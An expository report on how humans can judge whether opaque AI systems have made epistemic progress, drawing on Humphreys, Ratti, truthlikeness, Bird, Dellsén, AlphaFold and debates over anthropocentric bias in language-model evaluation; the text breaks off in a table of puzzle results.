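# How humans can judge whether a non-human reasoner has made epistemic progress

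## The question and the terms it needs

An inquirer or a field makes epistemic progress when it gets closer to the truth, gains knowledge or understanding, or gets better at solving problems. *Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021) gives the example of infectious disease, which physicians blamed on impure air from rotting matter until the germ theory replaced that view in the late nineteenth century. The people who judge such a change can normally follow the work that led to it, as a referee does when reading a paper or a teacher does when checking a student's answer line by line. Judging progress is harder when the work comes from a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. People still have to use their own standards, the only ones they have, to judge whether the machine now knows or understands more than it did before, or more than they do, if only to decide how far to rely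 on it.

The problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and to the philosophy of science. Because it involves both people and machines, this report uses the term *reasoning system* for anything that moves from information to conclusions in a way that can go right or wrong. People, research communities and weather-forecasting programs are all reasoning systems. A *standard* is whatever a judge uses to rank one state of such a system above another, such as the accuracy of its forecasts.

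### The anthropocentric predicament

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, used the term *anthropocentric predicament* for the problem that humans have to understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. He was answering the philosophers of science Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that philosophers had until recently treated science as something humans carry out and knowledge as something humans possess. Locke and Berkeley, for example, put the word "human" in the titles of their main works on knowledge. He argued that this view no longer fits a growing number of fields, where machines are better authorities than people.

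Humphreys thought computer simulation raised a harder problem than the old one of having to see the world from a human point of view. The equations and diagrams of traditional science suit human minds because people made them for human use. A simulation has to suit the computer as well. For example, chemists can calculate a molecule's energy levels directly from quantum mechanics only for the smallest molecules. For the rest, they choose approximations based partly on what a computer can finish computing.

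Humphreys separated two situations. In the *hybrid scenario* machines carry out at least part of science and humans still deal with the results, as the chemists do. In the *automated scenario* machines do all of it; a laboratory might pick its own questions, run the experiments and act on the findings with no person reading them. He found full automation more interesting philosophically, but he expected the hybrid scenario to hold in the near term and wrote only about that. The question of judging progress also matters most in the hybrid scenario, because people there still need to assess the results, whereas nobody would in a fully automated science. Human cognitive limits therefore stay part of the problem however good the machine becomes.

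### Two grades of opacity

Humphreys identifies opacity as the main obstacle and defines it relative to a particular knower. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time (roughly, those that bear on whether its result deserves belief). It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

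An astronomer who has never learned how a radio telescope turns a signal into an image faces the weaker sort of opacity, which she could remove by studying the electronics. More study will not remove the opacity of a large simulation, which runs through so many steps, so fast, that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples, raises the same difficulty. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies Humphreys's definition to machine learning, noting that such a model has too many weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) for anyone to watch them change during training, and that inspecting the finished model does not easily show which patterns it uses.

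Under this definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know *all* of its relevant elements, even someone who knows nearly all of them. Humphreys left readers to define partial and full opacity if they wanted to. What counts as relevant can also vary. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the theorem's justification, while another finds it too trivial to state.

The word "impossible" in the definition is somewhat stronger than the evidence for it, which concerns what people can do in practice. Humphreys accepted this and defended it. He thought that philosophers who reason about what could be done "in principle" miss practical facts, such as that a weather model is useless for prediction if its simulation finishes long after the weather has arrived. He also allowed that mathematicians might one day find exact solutions to equations that now need a simulation,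 which would remove the opacity of the path from model to result. Essential opacity is therefore a property of a process. People may still be able to reach the conclusion of that process by another route, so a judge who cannot follow the machine can look for one.

Even access to every step would not settle the matter. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks each molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, with no obvious way to find turbulence or temperature in it. The judge needs concepts that pick out what matters in the record, and some simulations produce patterns so new that scientists have to invent descriptions for them.

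### Ratti's reply

Humphreys later extended his worry from simulations to machine learning, where the computer constructs its own internal representations of the data. Emanuele Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, thinks Humphreys overstated how far this displaces humans. Ratti adapts to science two of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for meaningful human control of autonomous weapons.

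The *tracking* condition holds when an instrument, method or model responds to the standards that the relevant scientific community accepts, and scientists can establish that it does. The *tracing* condition holds when at least one scientist can understand, in the terms of the discipline, how it works and how it arrived at its result. Ratti illustrates both with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists track it by making sure that each stage meets current benchmarks, and they trace it when they can tell how the final product came about. Control increases as either condition is met more fully. Control does not guarantee success, since scientists may find that a method they can track falls short of their standards.

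Machine learning systems can fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy by detecting a non-medical mark accidentally included in the images. If scientists cannot tell which features it uses, they cannot establish that it responds to medical criteria, so tracking fails. Someone can also make the network's performance collapse by altering a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Tracing fails here because the processing is so complex that such attacks are hard to anticipate.

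Ratti accepts all this and makes two replies. He argues that opacity hurts some scientific goals but not others. In cancer genomics, a biologist who wants to explain a tumour has to show how its parts and activities fit together in a mechanism, and a large opaque model doesn't help with that. But a biologist who wants to sort tumours into molecular types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so tracking is still possible for that purpose.

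His other reply concerns the human controls that he thinks Humphreys overlooked. People define the scientific problem, collect and clean the data, decide how to train and validate the model, and choose how to measure its performance. At each stage they have to say what a vague value such as "representative data" means and which value gives way when two conflict. Ratti mentions one common measure, the F-beta score, and its arithmetic shows how much can hang on such a choice. *Precision* (P) is the share of the system's positive verdicts that are correct. *Recall* (R) is the share of the real positives that it finds. The score combines them:

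F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. Suppose that 100 patients have tumours. The old version of a system flags 60 people, all correctly, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. The new version flags 120 people and is right about 90 of them, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9. With β = 2, the score rises from about 0.65 to 0.87, but with β = 0.5 it falls from about 0.88 to 0.78. The new version is therefore better for a hospital that mainly fears missing tumours and worse for one that mainly fears false alarms, and nothing inside the system determines which priority to use.

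Ratti does not claim that this restores full control. Machine learning is good at prediction and classification, and a field that adopts it will tend to put those goals first, even if its members used to care most about explaining mechanisms. The tool thus influences the standards by which scientists assess it. This complicates judgments of progress, because a field can appear to advance when it has only shifted its aims toward what its machines do well.

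His tumour example also depends on an *outside check*, which will not always be available. An outside check is a test whose result depends neither on the reasoner's own verdict nor on the judge's agreement with its conclusions. The clinical and laboratory measurements provide one, as does a program that verifies a machine-made proof line by line. Without an outside check, control over data and metrics reveals much more about what the builders wanted from the system than about whether the system achieved it.

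### Human experts are opaque too

Human scientists are less transparent than the contrast with opaque machines suggests. Thomas Nickles, a philosopher of science who has written about machine learning as a kind of alien reasoning, points out that many ordinary human ways of finding things out are alien to the people who use them. Experts rely on skills they cannot put into words, so a good deal of their judgement is, in Humphreys's terms, opaque to them. A doctor, for example, may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but be unable to explain how. Nickles thinks this has always been a main reason philosophers have had difficulty explaining scientific discovery, and that it extends to expert practice in general.

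If opacity alone disqualified a reasoner, patients would have to stop listening to doctors. Patients have reasons to listen that do not require tracing the doctor's thoughts, such as a record of correct diagnoses. But Nickles himself limits the parallel with machines. People explain one another by beliefs and desires, and this works fairly reliably, especially within one culture, though nobody knows what the neurons are doing. It is much less clear that this works for a neural network, which may go wrong in ways that no human colleague would. What can carry over to machines depends heavily on how much of our trust in experts rests on their record and how much on their being people like us.

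Ratti notes that Humphreys considered the phrase "style of reasoning" for what computers bring to science but gave it up because "reasoning" sounded too human. The broad definition of a reasoning system avoids this problem by requiring only that the move from information to conclusion can go right or wrong. It leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles human thought.

### Progress and the signs of it

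A judge who cannot follow the reasoning has to rely on signs of progress. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) separates the question of what progress in science means from the question of how people can recognise it. An answer to the first question is a *constitutive standard*, which states what progress consists in. An answer to the second is an *indicator*, a sign that can be present without progress or absent when progress has occurred.

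A paper cited thousands of times has clearly influenced its field, but it may have moved the field in the wrong direction, which would not be progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes a step that is progressive from one that seems progressive on the available evidence, so a field could advance without anyone being in a position to know it. Dellsén further distinguishes changes that constitute progress from changes that merely promote it. A new concept may not be progress in itself but may still let scientists state a better theory years later. A machine that gives its users a strange new concept might therefore promote progress before it or anyone else has made any.

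Agreement with people is a tempting but poor indicator of epistemic progress in current AI systems. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that most evaluation of large language models checks whether their outputs look right, which includes whether they match human answers, and so risks mistaking skill with language for epistemic competence. Measuring agreement would also penalize a system that had surpassed its judges, because it would disagree with them wherever they were wrong. The same paper recommends examining the process behind an answer as well as the answer itself. That is sensible where people can do it, but Humphreys expected the process to be inaccessible to them.

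Even a perfect indicator would only show that a system had met some standard, and human standards vary and change over time. Scientists of different periods have held different views of what good science is. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, used *paradigm* to mean the theories, model solutions, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. A change of paradigm can therefore change the standards.

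This leaves three questions. Does a person who judges a machine by human standards beg the question by assuming that those standards are right? If a reasoning system and its judges hold rival standards, can there be evidence of progress that both would have to accept? What did philosophers learn from how scientists compared paradigms whose supporters disagreed about what counted as a good answer? Those scientists were all human and could argue with one another, which is a reason to be careful in applying the lesson to machines.

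## What epistemic progress is, and for whom

John Dalton thought atoms were the smallest pieces of matter. J. J. Thomson later concluded that they contain electrons, Ernest Rutherford found that most of an atom's mass sits in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr explained why atoms give off light only at certain wavelengths. Most people would say each theory improved on the one before it, yet all four are, strictly speaking, false. In *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018), the philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses this sequence to show that progress can't consist simply in discovering truths.

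Philosophers have mainly proposed replacing that simple view with one of four standards for what progress is, based on closeness to the truth, knowledge, understanding or problem-solving. They developed these standards for human science, but a judge can also apply them to a machine by comparing an earlier version with a later one. The same change sometimes counts as progress under one standard but not under another.

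### Getting closer to the truth

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who says it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says it has nine billion. Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for arguing that science advances by refuting theories, wanted to make this idea precise. He thought our theories were probably all false, so he could say that science makes progress only if some false theories were closer to the truth than others. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*.

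Popper defined a theory as closer to the truth than a rival if it has more true consequences without extra false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing true ones. Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose a theory wrongly implies that there are nine planets, and someone adds the truth that the Earth has one moon. The theory now also implies "there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon", which is a new falsehood. Adding any new truth to a false theory adds a falsehood in the same way.

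Tichý, Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto therefore measured how closely the situation a theory describes resembles the actual one instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains the method with a toy world that is either hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. A complete theory specifies all three features, and the simplest score is the share it gets right. If the truth is "hot, rainy, windy", then "not hot, rainy, windy" scores 2/3, "not hot, not rainy, windy" scores 1/3, and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" scores 0. A forecaster who moves from the theory that scores 0 to the one that scores 2/3 has made progress, even though both are false.

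Incomplete theories are harder to score. Oddie averages over all the possibilities a theory leaves open. On that method, "it is either rainy or not" scores 1/2 because it leaves everything open, while the false theory "hot, rainy, not windy" scores 2/3. That ranking seems right, since the first statement gives no information about the weather. Niiniluoto uses a more complicated measure that also gives a theory credit for ruling out possibilities. Oddly, under this measure a theory that is wrong about heat and rain can improve its score by adding a third mistake about the wind. No measure has won general acceptance.

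A more practical worry is that nobody can score a theory against the truth without already knowing the truth. Defenders of truthlikeness answer that a judge can estimate the score from evidence:

ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Here each Cᵢ is one complete way the world might be, Pr(Cᵢ | E) is its probability given the evidence E, and Tr(T, Cᵢ) is theory T's score if Cᵢ is true. Suppose a judge learns only that it is rainy and treats the four remaining possibilities as equally likely. "Not hot, rainy, windy" then has an expected score of 2/3, and "not hot, not rainy, windy" has 1/3. The judge can rationally prefer the first theory without knowing the whole truth.

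In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, Niiniluoto defends defining progress as increasing truthlikeness. He treats the practical and empirical success of science as an indicator of such progress, because he argues that this success would otherwise be a miracle.

### Miller's objection

Miller also objected to the new approach, and his objection matters a great deal for judging a reasoner that doesn't share our concepts. He replaced two of the three basic weather conditions, rainy and windy, with *minnesotan* and *arizonan*. Minnesotan means either both hot and rainy or neither, and arizonan means either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary leaves nothing out. In that vocabulary the truth is "hot, minnesotan, arizonan".

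| Theory in the old terms | Score | Same theory in the new terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 2/3 | Not hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 0 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 1/3 | Not hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1/3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 0 | Not hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 2/3 |

The best and worst of the three theories have swapped scores. The expected scores change too. A judge who learns only that it is rainy and scores the theories in the new terms gets an expected score of 1/2 for both theories compared earlier, so the evidence no longer favours either.

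Logic alone doesn't determine which vocabulary is basic, because each can be defined in terms of the other. Someone who grew up with our terms could call "minnesotan" an artificial concept built out of the real ones. But weather is rainy if and only if it is either both hot and minnesotan or neither, so someone who grew up with the new terms could say the same of "rainy".

Now suppose a machine has learned its own basic features from data, and that they differ from ours in this way. The machine replaces its description "not hot, rainy, windy" with "not hot, not rainy, not windy". A human judge would find that its score fell from 2/3 to 0, while a judge who counted in the machine's terms would find that it rose by the same amount. Both judges have the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

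The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two replies, one of which is that some concepts match the divisions in nature and others don't. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science is our best guide to which ones do. Critics object that a judge who doesn't know the right concepts can't estimate truthlikeness, but there may also be evidence about which concepts are right. If heat and rain cause things and minnesotan weather as such causes nothing, that is a reason to count in terms of heat and rain. A judge who is still unsure could weight each vocabulary by the probability that it's the right one.

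Tichý gave the other reply, using geometrical ideas that Oddie helped to develop. He denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one condition, but their supposed translations into the other vocabulary differ in all three, so they are not neighbours. The same two possibilities can't be both neighbours and not neighbours, so at least one of the translations must fail. This removes the contradiction, but if the two vocabularies describe different sets of possibilities, people who use one can't say whether people who use the other are closer to the truth.

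For someone judging a machine, the first reply is more useful because it gives them something to investigate. Miller's objection also applies only to theories that are partly wrong, since the same complete theory is true in both vocabularies and scores 1 in each. A judge can also decide beforehand which questions need answers. A farmer who needs to know about rain can score forecasts on rain, whatever concepts the forecaster used. This makes the comparison definite, but it measures progress on the farmer's question rather than closeness to the whole truth.

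### Knowing more

A theory can get closer to the truth by luck. Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that this isn't progress, and that science progresses only when it accumulates knowledge. He takes knowledge to require a true belief with adequate support from evidence. His main example is René Blondlot, a French scientist who claimed to have discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, from observations that were plainly unreliable. N-rays don't exist, but Bird asks us to imagine that they did, so that Blondlot's belief was true and science came closer to the truth by accepting it. Bird thinks this still wouldn't be progress.

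Others have tried to explain the example without giving up truthlikeness. Darrell Rowbottom argues that progress consists in reaching true theories, and that evidence matters because it helps scientists reach them. Niiniluoto and others say that a judge needs evidence to estimate truthlikeness, which explains why we hesitate to praise Blondlot even if he happened to be right.

The atomic theories are the main difficulty for Bird. Nobody can know something false, so it isn't obvious how replacing one false theory with another could add to knowledge. Bird replies that a false theory can have true consequences that scientists do know. For example, "there are nine planets" is false, but it implies that there are between seven and nine, which is true. As false theories improve, scientists know more of these weaker truths. His critics, including Niiniluoto, see problems with this reply.

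Bird's requirement would rule out some apparent progress in machines. The network that sorted medical images by an accidental mark gave many correct answers. But it would have given the same answers if the mark had been there without the cancer, so it is hard to say that it knew which patients were ill. Its developers could have learned this only by testing it on images without the mark.

### Understanding more

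Dellsén thinks Bird's account counts too much as progress in some cases and too little in others. Scientists could discover that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks near the city. They would gain knowledge without understanding births any better. In 1905, Albert Einstein explained why tiny particles suspended in a liquid jiggle. His explanation relied on a theory of heat that was still highly speculative, so on Dellsén's reading it wasn't yet knowledge. Dellsén still counts it as progress, because Einstein had found a correct explanation.

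His original account, from 2016, said that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more aspects of the world. In his later version, Dellsén defines understanding as the grasp of an accurate and comprehensive *dependency model*, which represents what a phenomenon depends on and what it doesn't. His example is an object of mass m on a stretched spring. If k is the stiffness of the spring and x is how far someone has pulled the object, then its acceleration on release is:

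a = −kx / m

The equation shows that a heavier object accelerates less and that the object's volume makes no difference. A model that also includes friction is more accurate, and one that explains the stiffness by the spring's material and coils is more comprehensive. Either change would increase understanding.

Bird replies that understanding is a kind of knowledge, namely knowledge of causes, so his account already covers it. Dellsén rejects this because of cases like Einstein's, where a correct explanation comes before the evidence that would justify believing it. We count Einstein's 1905 explanation as an advance because we now know it was right, which a physicist at the time could not have told from the explanation alone. Dellsén may be correct about what progress is, but anyone judging a machine today is in the same position as that physicist and needs the evidence Bird asks for.

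### Solving more problems

The three accounts so far all require some connection to the truth, but those of Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan don't. Popper and Kuhn agreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that science doesn't grow just by adding new truths to old ones. But Popper measured progress by closeness to the truth, while Kuhn measured it by the capacity to solve problems. By Kuhn's measure, for example, Bohr's theory was an advance on Rutherford's because it explained why hydrogen emits light only at fixed wavelengths.

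Laudan worked this out in detail. Some problems are *empirical*, like the one about hydrogen, and others are *conceptual*, such as a contradiction inside a theory or a clash with another accepted theory. Science progresses when scientists solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. What counts as a problem or a solution depends on the *research tradition*, Laudan's term for shared assumptions about what exists in a field and how to study it. This creates a difficulty when a new paradigm brings new problems.

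Bird objects that solving problems is too easy to count as progress if the solutions needn't be true. The medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had accepted some theory of how it does so, he would have solved a problem by the standards of his time, even though goat's blood doesn't split diamonds. Laudan would accept this consequence, because he thought that nobody can tell whether a theory is true, so an account of progress that requires truth would leave us unable to say whether science makes any. But this confuses what progress is with how people recognise it. Judges can use expected truthlikeness to estimate progress toward a truth they don't know.

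Yafeng Shan has proposed a version that depends less on what a community recognises. Stuart and Winters, in *Learning Curves in Orbit*, describe it as measuring progress by useful ways of defining and solving problems, meaning ways that others can repeat and extend to similar problems. On Shan's version, Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance could count as progress from the start, even though it went unrecognised for decades. On the older accounts, it became progress only when other scientists accepted it.

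Shan's change also helps in judging machines. On Laudan's account, a community can make progress by deciding that an unsolved problem was never a real problem. That decision is sometimes correct, but a machine's developers could likewise improve its record by dismissing the questions it fails. Checking whether a method works repeatedly on problems that somebody else chose makes it harder for them to do so.

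### By whom and for whom

Each of these accounts assumes that someone's theories, knowledge, understanding or abilities improve. Philosophers have usually taken this to mean scientists. In *Scientific Progress: By-Whom or For-Whom?* (2023), Dellsén calls this view the *by-whom conception* and argues against it.

Dellsén starts from an example of Bird's. Dr N. works in an unfashionable field, makes a discovery and publishes it in a journal. A few years later he has died, and the editor, the referees and the paper's few other readers have all died or forgotten it. Bird thinks the discovery is still scientific progress, because the scientific community can know something that none of its members knows. Dellsén agrees that it seems to be progress, but he thinks the reason is that the paper is available.

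He supports this with two variations. In one, a pandemic kills Dr N. and every other scientist at the same time, but the paper stays in libraries where other people can read it. No scientific community is left to know anything, yet the case for progress seems just as good as before. In the other, a group of medical researchers finds a cure that would make the rest of their work pointless and agrees to keep it secret. The group collectively knows something it has not published. So what a community knows can differ from what it makes available.

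Dellsén has two further arguments against the by-whom conception. If progress depends on what scientists believe, it could depend on whether a sceptical lab assistant counts as a scientist, which seems arbitrary. The conception also makes it hard to explain why the public should pay for science. Most taxpayers are not scientists, and they have little reason to fund improvements in other people's states of mind for their own sake. A defender can reply that better-informed scientists produce medicines and technology for everyone, but then the value lies at least partly in what others receive.

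On Dellsén's *for-whom conception*, progress depends on what scientific results make possible for the people who might use them, including doctors, teachers and policy makers as well as scientists. In *The Noetic Approach*, he combines this with his account of understanding, so that science makes progress on a phenomenon when newly public information enables relevant members of society to understand it better.

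This bears on whether progress needs a discoverer. Suppose a program, not Dr N., had found the result and written the paper, and no person had ever believed it. If progress consists in changes in individual scientists, there has been none. If it consists in changes in the community, the answer depends on whether the program belongs to the community, and deciding that is at least as arbitrary as deciding whether the lab assistant does. On the for-whom conception, the paper counts as progress if readers could learn from it, whether or not the program understood anything. But publication alone isn't enough, since a company could put all the weights of a neural network online without enabling anyone to understand the world better.

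Bird's account, by contrast, allows knowledge to grow without any human noticing, as Stuart and Winters point out. An AI model might contain a lot of knowledge that people can't get at, and science might already be making a great deal of progress this way.

I think the secret cure shows that whether a reasoner has learned something and whether others have benefited are separate questions. The researchers clearly learned something, even though the public gained nothing from it. Similarly, a private company's machine might learn a lot in a year without advancing science. A judge therefore has to say whether the question is about the machine or about the people who could use its results, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

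### What people in space research value

Michael Stuart and Sabine Winters studied progress by asking people who use AI at work. Winters interviewed 25 people in space research for 45 to 90 minutes each: 8 project managers, 7 permanent researchers, 4 postdoctoral researchers and 6 graduate students. Stuart and Winters asked what was good or bad about recent developments, without asking for a definition of progress, and then followed up on the answers that concerned knowledge and inquiry.

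Most participants talked about solving particular problems. One manager's team had built a system that examines phone-camera images of an astronaut's retina for early signs of an eye condition that long space missions can cause. Another manager was looking for software that could steer a lunar rover back into sunlight before its battery died. This manager had little patience for AI without a purpose and said some problems need only a good spreadsheet. Participants also valued AI for improving more general abilities, such as exploring designs or letting a probe adapt to a place nobody has seen.

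Stuart and Winters were struck that participants did not explicitly mention truth, knowledge or understanding when they assessed AI, and hardly mentioned opacity. This seems to be because participants could usually check the results. Engineers can weigh a component that AI has redesigned, or put a proposed flight path through the normal calculations. These checks work however the AI arrived at its suggestion.

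From this, Stuart and Winters propose an *ability account*, on which science makes progress when scientific abilities improve. It is close to the problem-solving account, but it also covers abilities that don't solve any existing problem, such as finding new questions. One objection is that people can be wrong about their abilities, as astrologers are when they claim to predict the future. Stuart and Winters answer that a genuine ability has to succeed reliably in the world. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, were wrong about what they were doing, but they had learned how to make oxygen.

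The interviews are good evidence of how some people in one field talk about AI, but weaker evidence about what progress is. Twenty of the 25 participants worked for a single large organisation, many of them had engineering tasks, and Stuart and Winters make no claim about science in general. Some of their material also supports the opposite view. One astronomer, speaking about research in general rather than AI, described how rewarding it is to understand how things work and connect. Another participant had hoped to use AI models to learn how dark matter is distributed near the centre of the galaxy, but was disappointed when the models couldn't distinguish between the possibilities with realistic observations. Stuart and Winters fairly describe this as a failure to gain an ability, but the ability was only worth having because it would have let people learn something true about dark matter.

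### AlphaFold and protein folding

AlphaFold is a good test of all these accounts because its success is clear but its reasoning is hard to follow. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. It learned to do this from shapes that experimenters had already found.

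The evidence comes largely from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where the score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. CASP is an excellent outside check because neither DeepMind's opinion of its system nor the assessors' expectations could affect the proteins' actual structures.

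The CASP score works much like the score for the three weather conditions, with positions in place of heat, rain and wind. So AlphaFold's predictions count as progress under the truthlikeness account. Miller's objection does little to weaken this conclusion, because biologists chose in advance what they wanted to know, and an entirely correct prediction gets the highest score however they describe it. A different measure might still reverse the ranking of two poor predictions.

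Bird can count AlphaFold as progress too. A predicted structure is rarely exact, but it can imply a weaker truth, such as that part of the protein lies within a small distance of a given point. AlphaFold's record in blind tests gives biologists good reason to believe many such claims, even though they can't follow the calculation. It counts as progress even more simply on the problem-solving and ability accounts, because scientists could not reliably solve an important problem without an experiment, and now they often can. The method is also repeatable and works on many different proteins, as Shan requires.

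The answer is less clear for understanding. On Dellsén's original account, reliable prediction was enough, so AlphaFold would qualify easily. His later account requires a better model of what depends on what. A published structure can help with that, for example by showing a biologist why a drug fits into one part of a protein. The biologist then better understands how the protein works, but not yet how it folds.

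"The protein folding problem" is a name for several questions. One is what shape a given chain will end up in, which AlphaFold often predicts very well. Others are which physical forces produce the shape, and what route the chain takes to reach it so quickly when it could bend in an enormous number of ways. AlphaFold outputs the finished structure, not the route, so a biologist could have a correct structure for every protein in the human body and still not know how any of them folded.

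Dellsén distinguishes progress on one topic from progress overall, which helps in judging AlphaFold. AlphaFold is clear progress on predicting structures and on understanding many individual proteins. It has so far mainly promoted progress on the process of folding, by giving researchers many more final structures that a theory of folding would have to explain. People who say that AI has "solved protein folding" are therefore right only about predicting structures, which is what CASP scores, and not about how proteins fold.

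## What makes a criterion human

A criterion can be human in three senses. It is *human-made* if people devised it, as they did the score that measured AlphaFold's success. It is *human-scaled* if people set it according to what humans can do, as when a pass mark equals the average score of law graduates. It is *human-only* if it is a sound way to judge human minds but not other reasoners.

People can devise a criterion that applies to every reasoner and doesn't depend on human ability. For example, people defined a prime number as a whole number above 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. A machine that classifies 91 as prime has made a mistake, because 7 × 13 = 91.

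A test is human-only if passing it is good evidence of an ability in humans but not necessarily in other reasoners. If a child answers twenty additions correctly, that is good evidence that the child can add, because children don't memorise thousands of sums. A machine with a huge table of stored answers could also get all twenty right, yet be unable to add two numbers that aren't in the table. "Correct" means the same thing in both cases, but passing the test is good evidence of the ability only for the child.

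Saying that a test can't apply to machines because people invented it is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, which is rejecting something because of where it came from. A test's origin can still be a reason to look for faults in it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro points out that people call octopuses intelligent partly because they open jars and find their way through mazes, tasks that people understand. A fish fails the jar test but may remember a large three-dimensional territory. The test's human origin explains why its designers overlooked this ability, but the test is bad for fish because they have nothing to open a jar with.

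### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, which is what someone does on a given occasion, from *competence*, which is the underlying ability. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and an anxious student may perform badly despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms so that they also apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

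Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this distinction in only one direction to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers ask whether a model that passes a test used a shortcut, but they seldom ask whether something kept a model that fails from showing what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

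The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that people also overestimate human competence when they compare non-human performance with it, and he coined the word *anthropofabulation* for this. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to tests of grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model but disregard the mistakes that people make.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which the conditions were also unequal. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in long nested sentences. But the people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

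### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf name two ways of being unfair to a machine. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. For example, Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned a higher probability. The question tests whether the model can make explicit judgements about grammar, which is a separate skill from following it.

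It isn't always clear which of a test's demands are separate from the ability it is meant to measure. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet and concluded from the poor results that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without tools. If researchers can call whatever a machine is bad at "auxiliary", no failure will ever count against it. Millière and Rathkopf reduce this risk by requiring that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability. A researcher can test the first requirement by removing the demand and seeing whether the machine then succeeds.

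The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is assuming that a machine lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from people. A machine might add numbers by a method no human uses. Millière and Rathkopf think such a machine can add if its method works for any two numbers, but a machine that only looks up stored sums can't.

Millière and Rathkopf treat human abilities as a first guide to what to look for, which researchers can revise as they learn how the machine works. Human-made criteria can therefore become less tied to human abilities over time. One could object that human thought is the only proper standard, because humans are the only clear example of reasoning in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree only that research probably has to start there.

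### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which led to a public argument about what a machine's failures show. They tested *large reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles because models may already have seen the answers to published mathematics problems. They could also make each puzzle gradually harder and check every move with a simulator.

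In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two colours of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping forward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

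| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where models began to fail almost every time |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n checkers of each colour | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Depends on the arrangement | Varied; about 30 blocks for the model DeepSeek-R1 |

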